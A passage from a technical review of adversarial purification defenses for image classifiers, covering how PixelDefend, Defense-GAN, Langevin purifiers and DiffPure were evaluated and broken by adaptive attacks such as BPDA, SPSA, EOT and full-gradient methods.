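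They also tested whether an image can be both probable and misclassified. They used a pretrained PixelCNN to flag every image above 4.68 bits per dimension, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples at 8/255. Then they added the PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood to the attack's objective and ran PGD on the sum. The new images fooled the classifier and were more probable than the clean images they came from, and the detector flagged none of them.

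This result undermines the argument from separate training, which was doubtful anyway. If the direction that raises the probability is barely correlated with the direction that causes misclassification, a step along one hardly affects progress along the other. An attacker would struggle only if the two directions opposed each other, and a space of 3,072 dimensions has ample room to achieve both goals.

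PixelDefend may still stop an adversarial image that evades the detector, because it can move each pixel value by up to 16 before the classifier sees the image. The adaptive version is more vulnerable because it leaves any sufficiently probable image unchanged. The clean images in this experiment averaged 3.02 bits per dimension, so many of the new adversarial images would probably fall below a threshold of 3.2.

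### The 2018 attacks

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack the classifier and purifier together. At ε = 0.031 on the full CIFAR-10 test set, an ordinary classifier with 95% clean accuracy was 9% accurate under attack when protected by PixelDefend, compared with the claimed 46%. The attack was completely ineffective when it used BPDA's approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

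Uesato and colleagues reached almost the same figure without any gradient. Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates a direction from the system's outputs:

1. Draw a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every colour value.
2. Run the whole defended system on x + δv and on x − δv, where δ is a small fixed size, and record the difference in the loss.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply by v. This is a crude estimate of the gradient.
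4. Average the estimates from many patterns, take a step, and return to the permitted range.

Because δ is not infinitesimal, the estimate can capture jumps that a derivative misses. SPSA lowered PixelDefend's accuracy to 10% at 8/255. In the same setup, the strongest attack computed on the undefended classifier left it at 75%. Uesato and colleagues warn that the attack took a lot of computation and that a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

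On PixelDefend, the gradient attack returned the original images, while SPSA and BPDA found adversarial examples for about nine images in ten. This gap points to a defect in the gradient, because SPSA is not generally a stronger attack than PGD. On a classifier with adversarial training, SPSA left 51% accuracy where PGD left 47%, and it succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

Neither study attacked exactly the system that Song and colleagues built. Athalye and colleagues used a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, because a trained one was available. PixelCNN++ describes each pixel by a mixture of smooth curves, which they converted into 256 probabilities to fit the greedy algorithm. This differs little from the original, since Song and colleagues also started from the PixelCNN++ code and replaced its output with 256 probabilities. Uesato and colleagues kept the range of 16 but replaced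 the greedy search with gradient descent on the likelihood, to avoid running the PixelCNN once per pixel. Either figure alone might partly reflect these changes, but this is unlikely because two different attacks on two different versions gave 9% and 10%.

The 70% claim is harder to settle because it came from PixelDefend combined with a network trained on one-step attacks, and neither 2018 study reports an attack on that combination. Athalye and colleagues report that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses multi-step attacks and reached 47% by itself. The network behind the 70% had 0% accuracy without PixelDefend, so the whole figure depended on the purifier. If PixelDefend contributes as little there as it did in the other two cases, almost none of the 70% would remain.

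Bai, Feng and colleagues later tried to repair PixelDefend in *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*. They replaced its row-by-row pixel order with a Hilbert curve, a winding path that covers the image block by block and so keeps neighbouring pixels close together in the sequence. They expected this to help the PixelCNN capture local detail better. Under BPDA, accuracy was 15% for the original PixelDefend, 39% for the Hilbert version, and 52% for a vote among eight Hilbert curves with different orientations.

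The attack behind these figures ran for at most 20 steps of size 0.5. If the step size uses the same 0–255 scale as the bound, the attack could move a colour value by at most 10 levels. Bai and colleagues give the bound only as "8/16", and 10 levels would fall short of 16. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Bai and colleagues also counted how many steps their attack needed, recording 20 for every image that survived. The average rose from 11 for PixelDefend to 17 for the eight-curve version, though they acknowledge that the 20-step limit constrains this measure. The higher accuracies may mean only that the attack needed more steps.

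## Defense-GAN, projection onto the range of a GAN (2018)

PixelDefend adjusts the input image. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces it with the most similar image that a GAN can generate before classification. In a study by Athalye and colleagues, BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% but left Defense-GAN's at 55%. A later attack that never differentiates through the purifier reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

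### Searching for the nearest generated image

The defender first trains a GAN on clean images. Samangouei and colleagues use a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with more stable training. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the vector z that minimizes the reconstruction error

e(x, z) = ‖G(z) − x‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the generated image and those of the input. The search has three steps:

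1. Draw R random starting vectors.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on e, changing z while the generator and x stay fixed. (In this section, L is the number of steps, not the classification loss.)
3. Keep the z with the lowest error and classify G(z).

With the usual settings of L = 200 and R = 10, purifying one image takes 2,000 evaluations of the generator, each with a backward pass, although the ten searches can run in parallel.

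The error has many local minima, so the search only approximates a projection onto the range of G. On clean MNIST digits with L = 100, a classifier behind Defense-GAN was 70% accurate with one starting vector, 98% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. A single descent therefore often ends at an image that the classifier labels as a different digit.

The number of steps also affects accuracy, as the table shows for one MNIST classifier behind Defense-GAN with ten starting vectors. The attacker uses a substitute classifier to compute a black-box fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

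| Steps L | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

More gradient descent steps keep improving the reconstruction of clean images, but beyond a certain point they reduce accuracy on adversarial images. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce part of the adversarial noise. Stopping the search early is therefore part of the defense.

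In theory, purification should do little harm to clean images, because with enough capacity and ideal training, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero. The claim that the search also removes adversarial changes is only a hypothesis, and no theorem guarantees that the generated image nearest to an attacked digit still shows the same digit.

### The claimed robustness

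Samangouei and colleagues tested white-box attacks on the 10,000 MNIST test images with L = 200 and R = 10. Their classifier A, a small convolutional network, labels 99.7% of clean digits correctly. FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 21.7% without a purifier and to 98.8% with Defense-GAN. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change δ that minimizes ‖δ‖ + c · F(x + δ), where F is large while the classifier is still right and c sets the balance. This attack reduced accuracy to 14.1% without a purifier and to 98.9% with Defense-GAN. Defense-GAN did less well on harder images: when classifiers had to recognize gender in photographs of faces, and Defense-GAN used only two starting vectors, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack ranged from 75% to 82% across four classifiers.

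The attacker in these tests also knew the random starting vectors, which makes the defense deterministic. Samangouei and colleagues report that withholding the vectors made little difference, so randomness does not explain why the attacks failed. They attribute the failures to the search loop, because an attacker has to unroll it and backpropagate through all L steps. As evidence, they cite classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM, which rose from 94.7% at L = 25 to 98.8% at L = 200.

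This comparison doesn't separate robustness from image quality. In the table above, accuracy on clean images rose by about six points between 25 and 200 steps. That table doesn't use classifier A, but better reconstruction could easily account for the whole four-point gain.

The published results also show a warning sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one. With the same ε, L and R, black-box FGSM left classifier A with 93.1% or 91.4% accuracy, depending on the substitute, while white-box FGSM left it with 98.8%. The black-box attack was stronger against all four classifiers, by five to seven points.

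### The gradient through the search

The difficulty lies in how z depends on x. With a single starting vector z₀ and a fixed step size η, two steps of the search are

z₁ = z₀ − η ∇e(x, z₀),
z₂ = z₁ − η ∇e(x, z₁),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. (Samangouei and colleagues print plus signs here, which would increase the error. Descent subtracts the gradient.) Substituting the first line into the second puts one gradient inside another:

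z₂ = z₀ − η ∇e(x, z₀) − η ∇e( x, z₀ − η ∇e(x, z₀) ).

The attacker needs the derivative of this expression with respect to x. Let A₀ and A₁ be the Jacobians of the generator at z₀ and z₁, and let H₁ be the matrix of second derivatives of e with respect to z at z₁. Since ∇e(x, z₀) = 2A₀ᵀ(G(z₀) − x), the derivatives are

∂z₁/∂x = 2η A₀ᵀ,
∂z₂/∂x = (I − ηH₁) · 2η A₀ᵀ + 2η A₁ᵀ.

A third step multiplies the whole second line by (I − ηH₂) and adds 2ηA₂ᵀ, and so on. After 200 steps, the contribution of the first step has been multiplied by 199 such factors. Each factor contains second derivatives, so the attacker has to backpropagate through each step's own backpropagation.

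The formula shows that depth alone need not destroy this gradient. Near a minimum where the error curves upwards in every direction, and with a small enough η, each factor shrinks the terms it multiplies. The contributions of early steps fade, but every step adds a new term and the late terms survive, so after enough steps the sum approaches the derivative of the exact minimizer. If the error curves downwards in some direction, or if η is too large, the factors exceed 1 and the gradient can explode. The restarts cause a separate problem, because a small change in x can change which of the ten candidates is best, making the output jump in a way that the derivative does not capture.

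The attack's weak results led Athalye and colleagues to conclude that unrolling the search breaks the gradient. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on distortion, so it should always succeed, yet they note that it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. The 30% does not match the MNIST results of Samangouei and colleagues, where the highest error under this attack is 8.4%, but a lower success rate makes the attack's failure even clearer. The attack also ran for only 100 iterations, so a bad gradient may not be the only reason it failed.

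### Searching over z instead of pixels

Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop with a method they call reparameterization. Suppose a differentiable function h produces only images that the purifier g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then write the adversarial image as h(z) and optimize f(h(z)) without differentiating g. If Defense-GAN projected perfectly, the generator G would serve as h, since the generated image nearest to G(z) is G(z).

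The attack therefore minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. It starts from the z whose image is nearest to x and runs for 50,000 steps, which takes less than a minute per image. Each gradient passes through the generator once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

This attack found an adversarial example for every image. The average change had a Euclidean length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Some increase is expected because the attack can only use images that the generator can produce, and these seldom include x itself.

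These are on-manifold adversarial examples, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged. They would also escape the detector that Samangouei and colleagues propose, which flags an input if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Under a perfect projection, an image made by the generator has zero reconstruction error, less than a typical clean photograph has.

### Why the real projection resisted

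When Athalye and colleagues gave these images to the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. The defense receives only the image G(z) and has to recover z by gradient descent from random starting vectors. It usually ends at a different vector z′, whose image differs slightly from G(z). Low-distortion attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, so this slight difference can move the image back to the correct side.

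Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, saw the same effect with photographs of faces. They searched for pairs of vectors whose images look nearly the same but receive different labels from a gender classifier. Of the pairs that stayed close enough, 57% received different labels. None did after passing through the whole defense, and they also attribute this to the imperfect projection.

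The search error thus protects Defense-GAN from an attack that assumes the search is exact. This protection is accidental, since a defender who improved the search to classify clean images better would weaken it.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA, using the identity as the approximation. The attack left 55% accuracy on MNIST, with a normalized distortion of at most 0.0051. They normalize by dividing the Euclidean length of the change by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the bound corresponds to a length of 4.0, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. This bound is almost three times the average change that fooled the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN is the one defense in their study that they count as only partly broken.

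As with diffusion purifiers, BPDA with the identity uses much of its distortion on changes that the purifier removes. The waste is large here because the generator's range has only as many dimensions as z, far fewer than the input's 784. Searching over z avoids this waste but must allow for search error.

### Allowing for the projection error

Jalal and colleagues combined the search over z with EOT in a 2019 revision of their paper. Their attack maximizes the average of

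loss( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ )

over random noise τ, subject to the same distortion bound of 0.0051. The loss is the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. The noise term always has length σ, so an image scores well only if the classifier also mislabels most points at that distance from it. Each step averages over 100 noise draws. A penalty, which grows whenever G(z) is too far from x, keeps the result within the bound.

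The noise roughly imitates the defense's failure to recover z exactly. The real error moves the image to another point in the generator's range, whereas random noise moves it out of the range. But the approximation was good enough, and it let Jalal and colleagues leave the search out of the gradient entirely.

With σ = 0.5, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. This result is for the version that Athalye and colleagues had tested, which takes 20,000 search steps from each of 20 starting vectors. With the original settings of L = 200 and R = 10, the projection is much less consistent, and different runs on the same image can return quite different reconstructions. For these settings, Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ between 1 and 3.5 on each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

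The 5% is the less certain of the two figures, because picking the best of six attempts against a random defense favours the attacker if the same run is used to select an image and to test it. For example, six independent attempts that each succeed 40% of the time would break 95% of images. The attack with a single σ avoids this problem, and it shows that most of the 55% that survived BPDA was due to the attack being weak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes Defense-GAN as broken by Jalal and colleagues.

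In 2020, Chen, Xie and Zhu revisited the gradient that the original evaluation had failed to use. They treated the search for z as a dynamical system and traced the path of z backwards to recover the gradient with respect to the image. They reported that this broke Defense-GAN more effectively than BPDA. If so, the search has a usable gradient, and the first white-box tests failed because of how they computed or followed it.

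### GAN inversion on photographs of faces

GAN inversion is the search for a z that reproduces a given image, and later generators made it practical for detailed photographs. Nie and colleagues compared three inversion methods as purifiers on CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, using the generator StyleGAN2. The first optimizes the generator's internal code for 500 steps, much as Defense-GAN does, but measures similarity with a perceptual distance instead of pixel differences. The second uses an encoder, a network trained to predict the code from the image in one pass. The third runs the encoder and then refines its code with 500 optimization steps. They also tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the image into a code and then decodes it.

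The table shows accuracy under BPDA with EOT at an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255. Nie and colleagues normally use 512 test images to measure robust accuracy. One classifier detects eyeglasses and the other detects smiles.

| Purifier | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smile, clean | Smile, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| GAN, optimization | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
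| GAN, encoder and optimization | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |

The encoder alone gives the lowest clean accuracy on both tasks and by far the highest accuracy under attack. One possible reason is that a less faithful reconstruction removes more of the perturbation, along with some facial detail. But a less faithful purifier is also further from the identity, which makes BPDA less effective against it, so the 75.0% may be partly due to a weak attack.

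The encoder-only purifier could have been tested with a stronger attack. Nie and colleagues chose BPDA because most earlier purifiers contain a loop that is hard to differentiate through, but this one has no loop, so an attacker can backpropagate through the encoder, generator and classifier without approximation. Jalal and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet and APE-GAN, two earlier defenses with differentiable purifiers. A full-gradient attack would probably lower the 75.0%, which is therefore best read as an upper bound.

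## DiffPure and its adjoint gradients (2022)

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure, their diffusion-based purifier, with GAN and VAE purifiers. On the same face photographs and under the same BPDA attack, DiffPure kept 90.6% accuracy on eyeglasses and 59.1% on smiles, compared with 75.0% and 40.4% for the best GAN. They also went beyond BPDA by attacking DiffPure with an estimate of the gradient through the whole purification chain. Published results for the strongest earlier purifiers came only from attacks that used approximate gradients or no gradients.

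### Langevin purifiers

These predecessors used energy-based models. Such a model is a network U that gives each image an energy, and an image's probability is proportional to e^(−U). Langevin sampling moves an image towards lower energy in small steps and adds noise n at each one:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + τ · n.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, ran 1,500 of these steps with τ = 0.01 before classifying the image. After enough steps the image no longer depends on its starting point. This removes the perturbation but eventually the object too, so they chose a length that preserves most objects. With 100 steps or fewer, the defense had almost no effect. On the whole CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255, accuracy was 84.12% without an attack and 54.90% under BPDA with EOT over 15 runs. The attack took about 2.5 days on four graphics cards.

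The full gradient takes a lot of computation here because each step already contains a gradient of U, so an attacker who differentiates the chain needs second derivatives 1,500 times in a row. Hill and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which they considered the strongest known attack on defenses of this kind. They also measured how fast two nearby images drift apart during sampling and found the process slightly chaotic. In their view this protects the classifier, because an attacker cannot get informative gradients through a chaotic transformation, which amounts to presenting gradient masking as a strength. They did see the risk of masking in two earlier energy-based purifiers, whose designers had attacked them by backpropagating through the sampling. Plain PGD on the classifier alone did as much damage as that attack or much more, and Hill and colleagues suspected that second-order differentiation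 had obscured the gradient.

In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) needed far fewer steps. They trained a network to estimate the score, the gradient of log p(x), which points in the direction that raises an image's probability fastest. Their purifier adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), follows the score without further noise, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 86.14% without an attack and 70.01% under BPDA with EOT over 15 runs. It fell to 67.60% with 50 EOT runs, so 15 were not quite enough to show the attack's full strength.

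Without the added noise, accuracy was 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under the black-box SPSA attack, a sign of gradient masking. With the noise, it was 70.01% under BPDA and 80.80% under SPSA. The noise may have removed the masking, or it may have weakened SPSA, which relies on small differences between outputs that now vary at random. An attack with the full gradient could have helped to distinguish these explanations. Yoon and colleagues define one but do not include it in their CIFAR-10 results for adaptive attacks.

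### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first adds noise to the input up to the diffusion timestep t*, with the closed formula for x(t*) given earlier. It then solves

dx = −½ β(t) · [ x + 2s(x, t) ] dt + √β(t) · dw

from t = t* down to t = 0. Here β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, dw is fresh random noise, and s is the score of noisy images at time t. The score is the diffusion network's noise estimate n̂ divided by −√(1 − α). An equation of this type is a stochastic differential equation, or SDE, and this one is the continuous form of the denoising update. DiffPure solves it in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 evaluations of the network.

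The choice of t* is a compromise because, in Nie and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They used t* = 0.1 for the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, and 0.15 for ImageNet. For the faces, with a bound of 16/255, they used 0.4 and 0.5. When they varied t* on CIFAR-10, however, the best values were 0.075 for the ℓ∞ bound and 0.1 for the ℓ2 bound. The optimum depends on the attack, and a stronger attack could favour more noise.

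### What the two theorems establish

Two theorems support the compromise. One concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images as both receive noise. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. Nie and colleagues prove that it falls at every moment of the noising process until the distributions coincide. They conclude that the noise washes out the perturbations and that, for any chosen threshold, some t* brings the divergence below it.

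The proof uses nothing specific to attacks, so the theorem holds for any two sufficiently smooth distributions. For example, the distributions of cat and truck photographs also converge as noise accumulates. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the perturbation disappears before the content that determines the label.

It also concerns whole populations of images, without their labels. If a dataset consisted of cat and dog pictures in pairs less than 8/255 apart, an attacker could swap the two pictures in every pair without changing the population. The divergence would be zero before any noise was added, yet an accurate classifier would get every image wrong. Real photographs do not come in such pairs, but an attacker who knows the purifier can look for something similar, an input that the denoiser turns into an ordinary picture of another class.

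For a single image, the noise at t* = 0.1 hides much less of the perturbation than the theorem might suggest. If the perturbation shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are about ten standard deviations apart, so someone who knew the perturbation could almost always tell them apart. Robustness at this t* must therefore come mostly from the denoiser.

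The other theorem limits how far purification can move an image. If the score network's output has a length of at most C_s / 2, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s,

where x̂ is the purified image, x is the clean one, γ is half the total of β(t) from 0 to t*, and C depends on the number of pixel values and the probability required. Both of the last two terms grow with t*, which is the argument for keeping t* small.

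The bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone exceeds 26 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, while the largest perturbation at 8/255 has a length of 3.5. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged, so the bound does not guarantee that purification brings an image any closer to the original.

### A second equation for the gradient

Whether DiffPure is robust was thus an empirical question, and testing it required a gradient. Nie and colleagues could not store the activations of 100 or more network evaluations, so they used the adjoint method. Its derivation starts from a single denoising step of size h:

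x(t − h) = x(t) + h · F(x(t), t) + noise, with F(x, t) = ½ β(t) · [ x + 2s(x, t) ].

Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to x(t), and let J be the Jacobian of F at x(t). The noise does not depend on the image, so it drops out of the derivative. By the chain rule,

a(t) = a(t − h) + h · Jᵀ a(t − h).

This is one factor of the long product of Jacobians. Moving a(t − h) to the left, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

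da/dt = Jᵀ a.

The gradient thus follows its own differential equation. The equation starts at t = 0 from v, the classifier's gradient with respect to the purified image, and its solution at t* is the gradient with respect to the noisy image.

To solve it, the attacker needs J at every moment, and J depends on the images x(t) that the purifier passed through. Checkpointing stores those images. The adjoint method recomputes them by solving the denoising equation in the opposite direction, from the purified image back to x(t*), with the same noise subtracted. Li, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*, had extended the method from ordinary differential equations to stochastic ones, with a memory-efficient way of reproducing the noise. One gradient for DiffPure then takes four stages:

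1. Purify the image and keep only the result x(0), along with the means to reproduce the noise.
2. Run the classifier on x(0) and compute v.
3. Solve the equations for the image and the gradient together, from t = 0 up to t*. Each step needs the activations of only one network evaluation.
4. Multiply the result by √α, the factor by which the noising stage scaled the input.

Memory use is the same for 100 steps as for 1,000.

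### The gradient of the equation and the gradient of the program

DiffPure solves its equation approximately with a program of 100 steps, and a PGD attack needs the derivative of that program. The adjoint method instead derives the gradient for the continuous equation and then divides it into steps, an order that the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls "optimize-then-discretize". The result only approximates the full gradient.

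The difference arises at every step. When the purifier moved from x(t) to x(t − h), it evaluated the network at x(t). The backward solver has only x(t − h), so it evaluates the network there. It therefore computes the Jacobian at the wrong image and recovers a slightly wrong x(t), from which the next step starts. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) attributes the adjoint method's errors to this second solve, which is needed because the method discards the original path. *ANODE* (2019) goes further, arguing that numerical instability makes it impossible to solve a general ordinary differential equation backwards. Denoisers are plausibly prone to this problem because they pull nearby images together onto the surface of natural images, so reversing the process drives the images apart and magnifies small errors.

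*A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022) derives the gradient error from a single step of Euler's method, the simplest solver and the ODE counterpart of the one in DiffPure. The error shrinks with the square of the step size, and it is zero if F is linear in the image, because the Jacobian is then the same at every image. For a neural network, the errors of many steps can add up to an inconsistent gradient.

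Nie and colleagues checked their gradients on a case with a known answer. They took one-dimensional data from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², for which the derivative of the purified value with respect to the noisy value is

σ² √α / (1 − α + σ² α).

For five variances between 0.01 and 1, the relative error of the adjoint gradient fell steadily as the step size shrank. But the score of Gaussian data is linear in x, so F is also linear and its derivative does not depend on x. Errors in the recovered value then do not affect the gradient, so the check leaves out the error that a neural network introduces. It also compares the adjoint gradient with the derivative of the continuous equation rather than that of the program.

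A more relevant test used the real networks. Nie and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 and report, without giving figures, that robust accuracy barely changed. Smaller steps should bring the adjoint and full gradients closer together, so accuracy should have dropped if the step size had seriously weakened the attack. The test could not reveal a programming error or a weakness that persists at every step size. Lee and Kim later compared the adjoint gradient directly with full and surrogate gradients.

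### The reported robustness

Purifying one CIFAR-10 image took about ten seconds, so Nie and colleagues attacked a fixed sample of 512 images from each dataset. They ran both the standard AutoAttack and its version for random defenses, which consists of two PGD attacks with EOT over 20 runs, and reported the lower accuracy.

The table compares DiffPure with the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture that used no extra training data. DiffPure itself uses classifiers with standard training.

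| Dataset, bound and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 91.79% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% |
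| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ bound, DiffPure also beat classifiers of this architecture trained with extra data, the best of which reached 62.70%.

With 512 images, the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, so the three-point lead with a ResNet-50 is less secure than the five-point lead on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 sample is also slightly easier than the full test set. At 8/255, ten of eleven adversarially trained classifiers scored higher on the sample, and the average gain over all eleven was 1.2 points. This raises the scores on both sides of the comparison alike.

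DiffPure had its greatest advantage against attacks that the competing classifiers were not trained on. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and t* = 0.125, its accuracy was 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks bounded by 8/255, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks bounded by 1, and 55.0% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. A classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks had accuracies of 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% under the same attacks.

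To check for gradient masking, Nie and colleagues ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10. DiffPure kept 85.42% robust accuracy, compared with 70.64% under AutoAttack, which they take as direct evidence that it is insensitive to gradient masking. This evidence is weak because DiffPure is random, so Square Attack has to compare noisy outputs to decide which changes to keep. The same pattern appeared when Yoon and colleagues added noise to a purifier that SPSA had broken. A partly wrong gradient could also pass this test.

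The DiffPure evaluation used 20 EOT runs because robust accuracy under StAdv kept falling until that number, whereas under the ℓ∞ bound it had stopped falling by five. Averaging over more runs reduces random error in the gradient, but it doesn't correct any error that the adjoint method might make on every run.

BPDA with EOT, the attack used on the earlier purifiers, left DiffPure at 81.40%, almost 11 points higher than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The adjoint gradients were therefore an improvement. The gap also means that the 54.90% and 70.01% for the Langevin purifiers are probably too high, and that DiffPure's 11-point lead over the better of them was measured with an attack known to be weak.

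### Randomness or a weaker attack

The most contested of the original results comes from a comparison of samplers. Every diffusion SDE has a matching ordinary differential equation,

dx = −½ β(t) · [ x + s(x, t) ] dt,

which in theory produces the same distribution of images at every time t but adds no fresh noise. With this deterministic sampler, the only randomness in the purifier is the noise added at the start. Nie and colleagues attacked both samplers with AutoAttack and the adjoint method, at 8/255 with t* = 0.1. The deterministic one had slightly higher clean accuracy, 90.79% against 89.02%, but its robust accuracy was 39.86% against 70.64%.

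They suggest that the deterministic sampler is more vulnerable because it introduces much less randomness. Some benefit from randomness is expected, because an attacker who cannot predict the noise needs an image that fools the system on most draws of the noise, rather than on one known draw. Not knowing the noise can never help the attacker, so unpredictable noise cannot make a given purifier less robust.

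The same gap would appear if the attack were simply weaker against the random sampler, which is plausible for two reasons. EOT has to average over 100 rounds of fresh noise as well as the initial noise, which makes each gradient less reliable. The adjoint method also evaluates the network at the wrong end of each step, and this error is larger when the steps are noisy. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, around t = 0.1, the fresh noise of one step shifts each colour value by about 0.046 on the scale from −1 to 1, while a step of the deterministic sampler shifts it by about 0.003. The Jacobians for the random sampler are therefore computed at images about fifteen times further from the right ones than those for the deterministic sampler, though how much this changes the Jacobians depends on the network.

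A third sampler in the same comparison does not fit either account well. It runs Langevin dynamics with the score of almost noise-free images. With the settings that Nie and colleagues selected, it adds noise of about 0.32 per colour value in total, as much as DiffPure adds at the start. Its accuracy under attack was only 38.54%, so randomness throughout the process did not guarantee robustness. Nie and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the sampler's use of the score at a single noise level, which they say makes it less robust to noisy or perturbed inputs.

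Later studies tried to separate the two effects by removing the attacker's uncertainty. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gave the attacker the exact noise that the defender would draw. A deterministic sampler lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise, and a random sampler did so only when the attacker also knew the noise of the denoising steps. Most of the measured robustness therefore depended on noise that the attacker could not predict. A real attacker cannot predict this noise, so the experiment does not show whether EOT failed to find adversarial images or whether few images fool the system on most draws.

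*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes terms for this division. It uses "bona fide robustness" for what remains when the attack and the evaluation use the same fixed noise. It attributes the rest to the greater difficulty of finding effective attacks on a random system, which it classes as gradient masking. That label is somewhat misleading, because part of the difficulty is real for any attacker who must choose an image before the defender draws the noise.

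*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), by contrast, attributes most of DiffPure's protection to denoising rather than randomness. It reports 88% robustness for the random version and 67% for one that always added the same initial noise, but rotating among just three noise patterns matched the random version. It also found almost no difference between random and deterministic versions of the Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues. However, 88% is far above the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had measured for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Unless the test conditions were much milder, the attack was weaker than theirs, so the 67% may also overstate robustness.

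A stronger attack on the random sampler tests the rival explanation more directly. The full-gradient attack by Li, Sun and colleagues in *ADBM* left DiffPure at 45.83% at the same bound, six points above the 39.86% that Nie and colleagues measured for the deterministic sampler. Most of the 31-point advantage that Nie and colleagues credited to randomness was therefore probably due to the weaker attack. The remaining six points do not measure the true benefit of randomness, because the deterministic sampler might also have scored lower under the stronger attack.

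## Lee and Kim's re-evaluation with surrogate and full gradients (2023)

Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through the deterministic sampler, which lowered its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 35.96%, from the 39.86% that Nie and colleagues had reported. DiffPure itself, which uses a random sampler, fell much further, from 70.64% to 46.84%. To attack DiffPure, Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with backpropagation through a purification run short enough to fit in memory.

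### A shorter run to differentiate

An attacker need not take the same 100 denoising steps as DiffPure. At any time t the network estimates all the noise in the image, not only the part that one step should remove, so a sampler can jump across many noise levels at once. Lee and Kim write such a jump, from a level with value α to a cleaner one with value α′, as

x̂ = [ x − √(1 − α) · n̂ ] / √α,
x′ = √α′ · x̂ + √(1 − α′ − σ²) · n̂ + σ · n′.

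The first line uses the noise estimate n̂ to guess the clean image x̂. The next line puts noise back, but only as much as belongs at the cleaner level. Part of it is the old estimate n̂ and part is fresh noise n′. Setting σ = 0 gives a deterministic sampler, and setting

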